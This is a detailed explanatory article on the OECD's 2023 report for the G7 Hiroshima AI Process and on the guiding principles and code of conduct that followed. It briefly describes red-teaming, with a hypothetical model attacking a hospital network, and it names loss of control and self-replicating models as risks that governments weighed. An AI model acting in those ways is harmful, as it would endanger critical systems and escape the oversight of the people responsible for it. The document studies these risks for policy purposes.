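# The OECD's 2023 report "Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI"

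## Why the G7 asked for a report on generative AI, April to August 2023

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, subtitled *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*, is a 37-page report published on 7 September 2023. It covers generative AI, meaning AI systems that create new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a prompt. One part describes how the technology developed, and the other gives G7 governments' answers to a questionnaire about its opportunities and risks. The OECD wrote the report for the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on generative AI that G7 leaders ordered in May 2023, and called the findings a "snapshot in time" of the first half of that year.

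### The institutions and the technology

The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part but is not one of the seven. The presidency passes to a different member each year, and that member hosts the summit, chairs the ministers' meetings and does much of the drafting. Japan held the presidency in 2023. The G7 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, so a presidency that wants evidence on a technical subject has to rely on outside analysts.

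For AI, those analysts were at the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This intergovernmental body in Paris has 38 member countries, and it gathers data, compares national policies and negotiates standards. Its members adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, the OECD AI Principles. According to 上河辺's overview for the Japanese institute JIPDEC, *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, the recommendation consists of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments on national policy and international cooperation. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. They are not legally binding, but the G20, which includes China and Russia, drew its own AI principles from them within weeks.

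The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings governments and outside experts together to work on practical projects, and its secretariat is at the OECD. Justin Trudeau of Canada and Emmanuel Macron of France conceived it during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019, according to slides on the OECD's work (Wyckoff, 2023). It started work in 2020 and had 29 members by July 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Governments soon encountered a broader term, "foundation model", for a model trained on large amounts of data that its developers or others can adapt to many tasks. This adaptability mattered for policy because a flaw in one such model could appear in every product built on it.

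Officials saw economic opportunity in generative AI as well as danger. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party wrote in *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a draft white paper dated 30 March, that foundation models could set off new economic growth. The party's project team quoted one expert who expected effects on nearly all existing white-collar work, and another who compared the moment to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

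Generative AI was also causing alarm. An open letter in March had urged a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Global Government Forum reported in *G7 leaders 'take stock' of AI amid calls for shared governance standards* that the chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense said on 3 May that unregulated generative AI left him "scared to death". Artists and writers were accusing AI companies of copying their work without permission. In the week of the Hiroshima summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate panel that government intervention would be critical, according to RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*.

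### Takasaki, 30 April

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. The G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) mostly covers other digital issues, including cross-border data flows, submarine cables, internet shutdowns and the right to repair, and has one paragraph on generative AI near the end. In that paragraph, the ministers recognised a need to "take stock in the near term" of the technology's opportunities and challenges, and planned further G7 discussions. They suggested that the OECD analyse the effects of policy and that GPAI run practical projects.

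They also recalled that the G7 had opened an international discussion of AI principles in 2016, which helped to prepare the OECD's 2019 recommendation. Japan also held the presidency in 2016, and its communications minister proposed guidelines for AI research at a meeting in Takamatsu. In 2023 Japan again chose to start with G7 talks and work through the OECD towards a set of principles.

The members did not agree on where the talks should lead. The EU was writing a binding AI law, while Japan had taken no direct steps to regulate AI. According to a Japanese newspaper's account of the meeting, carried by Asia News Network (2023), the EU wanted to treat intergovernmental talks on AI rules as a "long-term goal", and Japan secured the word "interoperability" in the declaration instead. The idea is that countries may keep different rules as long as those rules fit together, so a developer who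 has shown compliance in one country does not have to start over in the next. The term suits a group that cannot agree on a common law, partly because it commits them to little. As late as August, one of the Japanese government's expert advisers said that someone should research what interoperability meant in the Hiroshima process.

### Hiroshima, 20 May

Three weeks later, the leaders adopted a more urgent version of the ministers' paragraph. *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), from Japan's Cabinet Office, reproduces the digital passages of their communiqué of 20 May. The leaders changed "in the near term" to "immediately". They also replaced the plan to convene discussions with an instruction to ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI.

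The leaders named five topics that the discussions could include:

- governance
- the protection of intellectual property rights, including copyright
- transparency
- the response to foreign information manipulation, including disinformation
- the responsible use of the technology

All five come from Takasaki, with one change. The ministers had written of disinformation, "including foreign information manipulation". The leaders made foreign manipulation the topic and disinformation a part of it. Read literally, the new wording leaves out falsehoods that people spread at home, which worried at least one member. In June, Japan's science and technology minister, Sanae Takaichi, warned that fake videos during a disaster could delay evacuations and cost lives.

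The leaders made two other edits related to the dispute over regulation. At Takasaki, the ministers had wanted technical standards to come from "private sector-led" processes. The leaders dropped those words and added a promise that work on AI standards would be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suited the EU, whose AI law was awaiting a vote by the full European Parliament, though neither text records who asked for them.

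The communiqué contains no order for a report. The leaders recognised the need for a stocktaking without saying who should do it, and they only encouraged the OECD to "consider analysis on the impact of policy developments", which is different from listing the risks that worry governments. The deadline is also ambiguous. The English sentence ends "by the end of this year", which could be the deadline for setting up the process or for holding the discussions. Japan's provisional translation follows the first reading. According to the Cabinet Office's stricter summary of the leaders' lunch on 19 May, ministers should start quickly and report results within the year, and Japan worked to that timetable.

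### The working group and the questionnaire

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications launched the working group on 30 May, ten days after the communiqué. According to the ministry's slides from late June, *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), the group's members were the national officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. That helps to explain the speed and the continuity of the wording. The slides date the first meeting to 30 May, as Komiya (2023) had announced for Reuters in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, but 上河辺 dates it to 31 May. The second meeting was on 5 July.

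At the first meeting, the officials reviewed the next steps and the state of discussions at the OECD, which had begun work on generative AI in 2022. Japan also shared a summary of a paper by its AI Strategy Council, an expert panel that had first met on 11 May, and proposed it as a basis for the G7's debate. In June, Japan sent the other members a questionnaire about their views on generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. This request is the closest thing to a commission for the report.

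Japan therefore chaired the talks, sent out the questions and also answered them. The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of the council's third meeting on 26 June, records that the communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, asked the experts for help with the Japanese reply. He told them he wanted Japan to lead the discussion from the G7 to the rest of the world. One expert worried that cooperation with other governments might suffer if they thought Japan leaned too far towards using AI. The OECD analysed the answers, which gave that part of the exercise some independence from the chair.

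### Two parallel inputs

On 31 May, the day after the launch, the OECD held an online roundtable under its G7 mandate. Francesca Rossi of IBM, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Schönstein, a German government official, chaired it, and 14 other experts contributed, from organisations including Meta and the campaign group Access Now. They discussed how governments might control the release of powerful generative models, how to experiment with regulation, and how to measure what generative AI can do compared with people.

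According to the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI*, speakers favoured giving regulators, researchers and auditors some access to a model before deployment. Some wanted evidence standards like those for digital health products, which would require developers to demonstrate benefits and show how they had reduced harm. At the time, outsiders could often only send a model prompts through an interface and see its output, without access to the training data, so they could not evaluate it independently. Participants saw the lack of effective enforcement as the main difficulty in regulating AI. They also noted that language models were less accurate in languages other than English.

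The participants disagreed about what to regulate. Some of the written contributions warned against broad laws covering all AI and preferred separate rules for particular applications. Others argued that voluntary compliance was too weak for general-purpose models that might have dangerous capabilities, and that governments should require developers to test for them and file risk evaluations. Participants also disagreed about labelling AI-generated content. A sceptic gave the example of customer support, where a human agent may rely on AI a little or almost completely, so no label could show whether the person or the AI had done the work. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps remarks anonymous. The summary of the discussion covers the arguments well but rarely shows how many people held each view. The OECD posted it on 16 August, three weeks before the report.

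The second input came from the data protection and privacy authorities of the G7 countries, which already had regulatory powers. On 21 June they adopted a joint text, and its most consequential line may be that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses". While ministers were discussing what governance generative AI might need, the privacy authorities were saying, in effect, that companies already had duties.

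In their *Statement on Generative AI* (2023), the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities asked what legal authority developers had for processing personal information, especially children's, in training data, users' conversations and model output. They raised the risk of attacks that extract personal information from a trained model. They wanted people to be able to see, correct and erase information about themselves, which is difficult after a model has been trained on the information, because the model doesn't hold it as a record that somebody can look up. They also asked who in the supply chain is responsible when one company builds its model on top of another's. They wrote that developers should design for privacy from the start and document their choices in a privacy impact assessment.

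Italy's data protection authority had recently suspended generative AI services temporarily over a possible breach of data protection law. It lifted the suspension once the provider improved transparency and users' rights. On 2 June, Japan's data protection commission cautioned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal information.

Both inputs went partly beyond the leaders' five topics. The experts spent a third of their agenda on a question that led them to discuss jobs and wages, which the leaders had not listed. Privacy appears in the communiqué as a value that G7 members share, but not as a topic for the Hiroshima process. The leaders had listed only what the discussions "could include", so other topics were not ruled out.

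### July and August

The ministry's slides from late June show a leisurely schedule. The working group would compile the stocktaking at its second meeting, Japan would draft an outcome, and ministers would finalize it at one meeting between autumn and the end of the year.

By 4 August the G7 members had agreed on an expanded timetable, which Matsumoto reported at the council's next meeting, according to the minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Ministers would also meet online in September, with an interim report. Leaders would then hold a video call in the autumn, a session with other countries and companies would take place in Kyoto on 9 October, and ministers would meet again before the final report went to leaders. Events in the United States had added to the pressure. Takaichi told the same meeting that in July the US government had sought voluntary safety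 commitments from the main AI developers, and that four American companies had founded an industry body for safe development at about the same time.

The OECD had to finish the report in time for the September meeting. Japan had not finished its own answers by 26 June, so the OECD had the complete set of answers for at most ten weeks before publishing, and it did most of the work in July and August. Meanwhile, Japan was writing its own proposal for the ministers' interim report. Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser who led the government's AI team, warned the council that the negotiations might require flexibility.

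## What the report found, September 2023

The OECD wrote the report's first chapter, on the rise of generative AI, from data it already held, as 上河辺 explains. That chapter covers what investors, developers and journalists were doing, and the questionnaire chapter covers what governments thought, but neither measures harm directly.

### Counting the boom

Generative AI grew out of the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers introduced in 2017. It processes the words of a text in parallel and learns how they depend on each other. Developers could then train much larger models, and in late 2022 one of these powered ChatGPT, which became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. According to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a later chapter that restates several of the report's findings, training such models took so much computing power, data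 and specialist labour that few organisations outside well-funded companies could afford it.

Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, estimated that worldwide venture capital investment in generative AI was about $12 billion in the first half of 2023, the period the report covers. She gave the figure in an interview in Capgemini Research Institute's *Towards an Equitable Global Digital Transformation* (2024). Venture capital is money invested in young companies in return for part ownership. In its 2024 chapter, the OECD later put the full-year totals at $1.3 billion for 2022 and $17.8 billion for 2023.

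The OECD attributes the rise in generative AI investment largely to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Without that deal, the total for 2023 drops to $7.8 billion, which is still six times the 2022 figure. The effect on the $12 billion half-year estimate could be larger. Microsoft announced the investment in January 2023, and if the data assign the whole sum to that date, it makes up five-sixths of the estimate. All other generative AI start-ups worldwide would then have raised about $2 billion. That is still more than they raised in the whole of 2022, but the increase is much smaller.

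The OECD also reported that generative AI's share of all venture capital for AI rose from 1% in 2022 to 18.2% in 2023. The share rose partly because the total fell, from $213 billion in 2021 to $98 billion in 2023, as interest rates rose and the enthusiasm of the pandemic years faded. The 1% figure implies a total of roughly $130 billion for 2022. If the total had stayed at that level, generative AI's share in 2023 would have been about 14%.

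The venture capital data come from Preqin, a company that sells information on private investment. The OECD identifies AI start-ups using Preqin's categories and an automated search of company descriptions for keywords such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "autonomous vehicles". A founder's choice of words can therefore affect whether a company is counted as an AI start-up. Venture capital figures also exclude what large companies such as Google and Meta spend on their own models, so they are a poor measure of the total cost of developing the technology.

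In a later analysis, the OECD estimated investment at $2.8 billion for 2022, $15.3 billion for 2023 and $35.3 billion for 2025. Investment grew about five and a half times from 2022 to 2023 on these figures, compared with almost fourteenfold on those in the 2024 chapter. Both sets support the claim that investment rose sharply, but the growth rate depends heavily on the 2022 figure, which is small and uncertain.

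### Incidents in the press

The OECD also used news reports to count incidents and hazards involving generative AI, and found a steep increase from 2022. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly have led to harm.

The OECD publishes these counts as a three-month moving average, which smooths out sudden jumps. The articles come from Event Registry, a database of online news, and software groups those about the same event, so fifty articles about one faked video should count once. The OECD has changed its grouping method and warns that results may differ from its earlier analyses, so the curve in the 2024 chapter is not a simple extension of the one from September 2023. The public version of the tool, the AI Incidents Monitor, came out after the report. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation,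 told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the OECD launched it in November 2023.

Such a curve could rise for at least three reasons. Generative AI may have become more harmful, more people may have used it, or journalists may have become more interested in it. The last two were certainly happening after ChatGPT's release. A count of press reports cannot separate these causes, and it does not show the number of incidents per user, which could fall while the total rises. It also misses harms that the press never reports. For example, someone rejected for a job by a biased system may not know there is anything to report.

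The count does show that by mid-2023 some of the misuse governments were discussing had already happened, though nobody could say how common it was.

### The governments' answers

In their statement of 7 September, the G7 digital ministers described the report as the work of the OECD's secretariat, based on input from the Hiroshima working group. The questionnaire was therefore a survey of governments only. The ministers planned to consult companies, researchers and the public later, in the G7's further work.

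G7 members agreed most clearly about the benefits of generative AI. According to the OECD, they unanimously named productivity gains, innovation and entrepreneurship, and solutions to global challenges among the greatest opportunities, including for emerging and developing economies. They also stressed that generative AI could improve health care, help address the climate crisis and support progress towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

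These answers were mostly expectations. Some early evidence of productivity gains came from particular tasks. Sheehan told Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024 that AI was more than halving the time software engineers needed for a specific task. For whole economies, only forecasts existed, such as Goldman Sachs's estimate that generative AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years. The climate benefit was even harder to establish, because AI can make other activities more efficient, but training and running large models takes a great deal of electricity and water. Plonk said in the Capgemini Research Institute interview that both effects needed better measurement before anyone could know the net result.

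According to 上河辺, every government that responded named disinformation and the associated manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named infringement of intellectual property rights and threats to privacy. This category of disinformation is wider than the one in the leaders' communiqué, which focused on foreign manipulation, because it also includes falsehoods spread at home.

The technical reason for the concern was that generative AI had made convincing text, images and voices easy to produce, while detection methods had not kept up. The OECD cited research from 2023 that found no reliable way to identify AI-generated content. Even watermarks, hidden signals that a developer builds into a model's output, did not solve the problem.

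Intellectual property was less settled, because governments could agree that infringement was a risk without agreeing on what counted as infringement. Whether developers could legally train models on copyrighted material without permission depended on the country. In the United States, the courts were considering whether such training was "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission. Japan's law was unusually favourable to developers, though its copyright exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright holder. Plonk overstated the exception when telling the Capgemini Research Institute that Japan had removed all copyright protections from generative AI training.

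The report raised privacy concerns about both the collection of personal data and models' ability to infer facts that people never disclosed. The OECD cited research suggesting that language models could make such inferences on a scale not seen before. EU law also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, which a company may struggle to provide if nobody can interpret the neural network that made it.

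Bias and discrimination came next. One of the OECD's examples was an image generator that produced sexualised pictures of women but showed men as professionals.

The ministers' list of shared concerns, drawn from the report, included transparency, fairness, security and safety alongside these leading risks. The list is awkward to rank because it mixes risks with properties that governments want AI systems to have. Better transparency, for example, could help a regulator deal with copyright, privacy and bias at the same time.

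### Different laws, common concerns

According to the OECD's web page *Generative AI*, the report also covered what governments were doing to fill policy gaps. Their approaches differed widely. In its 2024 chapter, the OECD contrasted the EU and Canada, which were working on economy-wide AI laws, with the United Kingdom and the United States, which relied more on sector-specific rules.

The EU's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban some uses, such as social scoring by governments, place obligations on high-risk ones, and require openness about others, such as chatbots. Canada had required impact assessments for automated decisions in public services since 2019, and had a bill for the private sector before Parliament. The British government had proposed principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, along with "sandboxes" in which companies can test products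 under supervision. US agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission applied existing consumer law to AI. Japan had published seven principles for human-centric AI in 2019 and had no general AI law.

Most of these plans predated ChatGPT. They were usually written for systems with a known purpose, such as screening job applicants, and a regulator can write rules for that purpose. A foundation model has no single purpose, so the OECD asked how rules could keep it safe in settings for which nobody had designed or tested it. No G7 member had an answer that had been tried in practice.

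This limited what the members could do jointly. The ministers had already accepted in April that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", according to their declaration, which Nishigata quotes in *Greetings from Hosting Government*. The action plan they endorsed at that meeting called for a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, and for joint support of technical standards. No member had to change its law for any of this, or for the guiding principles, code of conduct for developers and joint projects that ministers backed when they received the report.

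### How far seven or eight answers can go

The OECD had at most eight answers to analyse, even with a separate reply from the EU, so one government's answer can change a result considerably.

| Members naming a risk | Share if seven answered | Share if eight answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 38% |
| 4 | 57% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 63% |
| 6 | 86% | 75% |
| 7 | 100% | 88% |
| 8 | – | 100% |

Each answer accounts for 14.3 percentage points if seven members responded and 12.5 if eight did, compared with a tenth of a point in an opinion poll of 1,000 people. "Most" members could mean anything from four out of seven (57%) to seven out of eight (88%). If four out of seven named a risk, one different answer would have reduced that majority to three out of seven.

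The OECD surveyed the G7 members themselves, not a sample, so if every member replied, the results have no sampling error. But each answer is one government's official position, and it counts equally whether the country is home to most of the leading developers or almost none. The answers are also not fully independent, because France, Germany and Italy belong to the EU. If the EU answered separately, half of the eight replies came from places that would later share the same AI law.

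Unanimous results are the most reliable under these conditions. The agreement on disinformation and on the three main opportunities does not depend on the choice of a cutoff. The ranking of the risks below disinformation is much less reliable.

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, repeated that ranking to the House of Commons industry committee in 2023. He said the OECD had "canvassed all of the G7 digital and tech ministers" about the main risks and benefits of AI, and he listed disinformation first, followed by copyright, privacy, and then bias and discrimination, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He used the ranking again before the ethics committee on 25 October and argued that privacy's third place showed the importance of protecting it (openparliament.ca, 2023).

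Third place in this survey is weak evidence that privacy deserves the priority Dufresne wanted for it, though it may well deserve it. A single reply could separate third place from second or fourth, and 上河辺 groups copyright and privacy as risks that most respondents named. Dufresne also made the survey sound more independent than it was, since the questions came from the chair of the talks, not the OECD.

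### The effect of the questions

In the Japanese text of their September statement, the G7 (2023) ministers described the report as a summary of priority risks, challenges and opportunities, based on the priorities that the leaders had stressed at Hiroshima. Disinformation and intellectual property were among the five topics in the leaders' communiqué. Both then came out as leading concerns in the questionnaire, so the governments were partly confirming an agenda that their own leaders had set a month before it.

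Privacy and bias are more interesting because they ranked near the top without being among the five topics. Either the members raised them unprompted or Japan had offered a wider choice of answers than the communiqué's list. Either way, that list did not fully determine the answers.

Governments could also name a risk without giving anything up. The survey would have revealed more about members' priorities if they had had to divide a fixed budget among the risks, or say which benefits they would give up to reduce each one. Disinformation is an easy choice when there is no trade-off, since no democratic government favours it, but copyright is harder because stronger protection for artists can raise costs for the AI companies a government hopes to attract.

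Even a perfect survey of this kind would have recorded only perceived risk. To measure the danger from AI-generated disinformation, researchers would need to know how much of it people saw, how many believed it and what they did as a result. The incident count in the first chapter doesn't measure these things. It also isn't an independent check on the officials' answers, because it is based on news reports, which officials read too. Sheehan told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the G7 work was meant to understand "issues and concerns" and help develop an evidence base, and the survey is good evidence of the concerns.

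The OECD described the results only as "indicative of trends" and said they were meant to help guide the G7's discussions on common priorities. The method suits this purpose fairly well, because a chair who needs every member to sign a text has to know what each is willing to discuss. Seven or eight answers are enough to cover the whole group.

### Loss of control and severe misuse

The rankings of leading risks that 上河辺 and Dufresne took from the report leave out two of the gravest dangers that AI researchers were debating in 2023. These are that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems, and that AI could be severely misused, for example to help build weapons. The ministers' list does include "security and safety", which is broad enough to cover both. The omission is hard to interpret because Japan's form may not have offered these dangers as answers, in which case their absence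 is no evidence that governments dismissed them. The OECD also described the leading risks as threats "in the near term", which favours problems already in the news.

Another OECD survey from the same year had different respondents and questions, and its results differed too. The OECD asked its Expert Group on AI Futures about future risks. The experts were sharply divided on loss of control, which some rated among the most important risks and others among the least important. They agreed more about the lack of robust methods for aligning AI systems with human values, which they ranked among the most important future risks. They also agreed on several remedies, including liability rules for harm caused by AI, bans on certain uses, and controls on the training and deployment of high-risk models. Moratoriums on advanced AI had less support.

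In November 2023, less than two months after the report came out, 28 countries and the EU signed a similar warning, the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit in the United Kingdom. The signatories included all the G7 members. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic harm". The British hosts had probably asked the G7 governments about a different set of dangers, though the governments may have changed their minds since the summer.

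## From the report to the guiding principles and code of conduct, September to December 2023

The G7's digital ministers met online on 7 September 2023, the day the OECD published the report. The meeting lasted an hour, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), so officials had almost certainly settled the ministers' statement beforehand. In it, the ministers (G7, 2023) welcomed the report, summarised the risks and opportunities it identified, and promised guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The principles would form the basis of a code of conduct, which the ministers called one of the "most urgent priorities for global society" because the technology was improving quickly. They also listed ten principles that the final text could include.

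The shared date makes it unlikely that the published report shaped the ten principles. Earlier versions could have influenced them, because the answers came from the G7's own working group. The wording of the principles is better evidence of where they came from.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text, along with a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Six of the G7's ten principles closely follow the headings of these commitments.

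| White House, July 2023 | G7 ministers, 7 September 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "Publicly report models' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |
| "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | "Work toward responsible information sharing among organizations developing AI and governments" |
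| "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | "Invest in robust security controls, including cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" |
| "Develop and deploy mechanisms that enable users to understand" | "Develop and deploy mechanisms such as watermarking or other techniques to enable users" |
| "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" | "Prioritize research to mitigate societal, environmental and safety risks" |
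| "help address society's greatest challenges" | "address the world's greatest challenges" |

The other two American commitments, on testing models and on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, largely overlap with the G7's principles on safety before release and vulnerabilities after it. Only two of the ten G7 principles, on risk management plans and technical standards, have no corresponding American commitment of their own.

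The G7 ministers did change the American commitments. The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than any yet released, while the G7 addressed advanced AI systems in general. The companies had promised to mark audio and visual content, and the G7 extended this to all AI-generated content. The ministers also left out the references to "harmful bias and discrimination" and privacy in the White House heading on research, although both were leading concerns in the report.

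The plan for a code also predated the questionnaire that Japan sent out. On 31 May, the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager announced that the EU and the United States were writing a voluntary code for AI companies. They intended to present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023). Gianclaudio Malgieri and Gautam Kamath wrote in *Generative AI*, a November 2023 paper for the think tank CERRE, that the G7's principles and code were "based on EU and US drafts".

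### From ten principles to eleven

By mid-October the G7 had a draft of eleven principles, and the European Commission held a public survey on it from 13 to 20 October. On 30 October the leaders welcomed the final principles and the code of conduct in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The table compares the ministers' list with the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*.

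| Principle | 7 September | 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reducing risk | Safety measures before deployment | Measures throughout development and deployment |
| 2. Problems after release | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse |
| 3. Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The same, with accountability as a further aim |
| 4. Sharing information | With governments, civil society and academia | The same, plus industry and reports of incidents |
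| 5. Risk policies | Develop and disclose them | Develop, implement and disclose them |
| 6. Security | Cybersecurity and insider threats | The same, plus physical security |
| 7. Identifying AI content | Watermarking or other techniques | The same, "where technically feasible" |
| 8. Research | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Societal, safety and security risks |
| 9. Global challenges | Climate, health and education | No real change |
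| 10. Technical standards | Develop them and align with them | Develop them and, "where appropriate", adopt them |
| 11. Data | None | Data input measures, with protection for personal data and intellectual property |

Most of the additions make the principles more demanding. A company could have followed the September list by writing and publishing a risk management plan without using it, but the October list includes implementing the plan. Incidents, misuse and physical security were in the mid-October draft, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, so governments had added them before the public survey.

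The condition on watermarking, "where technically feasible", was not in the mid-October draft, five weeks after the report. On 24 October, the Software & Information Industry Association, a US trade group, told the American government that existing technology could not reliably identify AI-generated text. SIIA (2023) asked the G7 to recognise the need for more research and to bring this principle as close as possible to the White House commitment. The final text, six days later, included the condition. Others may have asked for the same change, but the timing makes the consultation a likelier source than the report.

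A smaller edit to the same principle removed a privacy protection. Under the draft, a watermark would identify the model that made the content "without including user information". In the final version it "need not include user information", which is almost exactly the White House wording and no longer rules out including users' details.

The new eleventh principle also changed after the consultation. The G7 draft had called for "data input controls and audits", and said organisations "should commit" to safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material, particularly before and during training. SIIA objected that this would prejudge the court cases over training, and suggested simply stating that companies should comply with existing copyright law. The final version dropped the audits, and its explanation mostly "encourages" organisations to manage the quality of their data, although the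 heading looks stronger because it names personal data and intellectual property. Organisations should still comply with the law and support "appropriate transparency" about training data.

### What the code adds

The eleven headings of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are almost identical to those of the guiding principles. The two documents differ in the detail under the headings, and the first action, on testing, has the most detail.

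Suppose a company is training a model that can write and run software. Under action 1, its own staff and independent outsiders should both test the model in a secure environment at several points, especially before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully. They might ask the model to break into a copy of a hospital's computer network. If it succeeds, the company should reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse or by limiting that ability to verified security researchers. The company should also document the tests and record the datasets, processes and decisions behind the model, so that someone can later trace how a problem arose.

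The code asks testers to consider seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and society, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
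- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

The company should also publish the red-teaming results in a transparency report (action 3), and it could pay outsiders who find further flaws after release (action 2).

This is much more specific than the guiding principles, but it doesn't define when a model is safe enough for the company to release. Tests should ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the G7 set no threshold for "unreasonable". Two companies could get the same result from the hospital test, make opposite decisions about release, and both say they had followed the code.

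The list of risks also helps show where the code came from. The White House had asked companies to test for risks from weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems and self-replication, and for societal risks such as bias. The G7 kept all five, expanded them and added disinformation and chain reactions. The two texts share 27 consecutive words in the item on hacking, and another 20 words match in the passages on detecting insider threats. Weapons and self-replicating models were not among the report's leading risks, so the G7 evidently took the most severe risks on its list from the American commitments.

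### Criticism in autumn 2023

Civil society groups worried most about enforcement. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) pointed out that the principles would give people harmed by an AI system no regulator or court to complain to. He wanted companies to withdraw products they couldn't make safe and to disclose near misses as well as serious incidents, but the G7 adopted neither proposal.

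Shrishak also wanted to turn a passage in the draft's introduction, against organisations developing or deploying systems that "violate human rights", among other harms, into a full principle. The G7 left the passage in the introduction and deleted those three words, though the final text still rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to human rights. In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data proposed a principle on involving affected communities in oversight, but the final list does not include one.

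Companies as well as campaigners objected to vagueness. The consultancy EY (2023) asked for definitions of "advanced AI system", "risk-based approach", "incident" and "audit", and for criteria for judging a system's risk. It also doubted that companies would share their weaknesses widely, and suggested that they report them in confidence to a trusted expert body. SIIA wanted the G7 to cover only models more powerful than the current frontier. It got part of what it wanted, since the final text refers to "the most advanced" systems where the draft said "advanced".

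The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the whole text depended on a "risk-based approach" without any method for grading risks. He also objected to treating existing legal duties as aspirations. He thought the code's last action, on personal data and intellectual property, should have started with the sentence about obeying the law instead of ending with it. He considered five topics worth keeping as principles: risk management, transparency, sharing information about incidents, security and the identification of AI content. He saw most of the value in the code's details, such as its list of risks to test for.

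Sanchez-Graells found it "striking" that both the EU and the United Kingdom could support the texts when the EU was finishing a binding law and the British government opposed new regulation. This is probably the most damaging criticism, because a text that fits both policies requires little change to either. The lawyers Schildkraut and Millar (2024), in *The Illusion of International Consensus*, also examined the different approaches to AI behind the common code.

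The G7 presented the principles and code as guidance for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that Vestager had said much the same in May, when the EU's law was up to three years from taking effect. The leaders called the texts living documents, which they could revise as the technology changed. They also promised to develop ways of monitoring companies. The G7 had accepted differences between countries from the start, and wrote that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to putting the texts into practice.

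A voluntary code can still affect binding law. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the EU's AI Act said the code had directly inspired some of its sections, and gives Article 52, on transparency, as the example. But the EU's draft had contained transparency duties since 2021, so the code can only have influenced later changes to them. Officials from the United States, Japan and the EU also told CSIS that the G7's work had helped their regulatory efforts, though they had an interest in praising it.

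### The December framework

On 1 December the ministers adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which they called the "first successful international framework" of its kind. Its four parts are the OECD's report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct and joint projects. The ministers also agreed a work plan for Italy's 2024 presidency, which included winning support from more governments and persuading more companies to commit to the code (G7, 2023).

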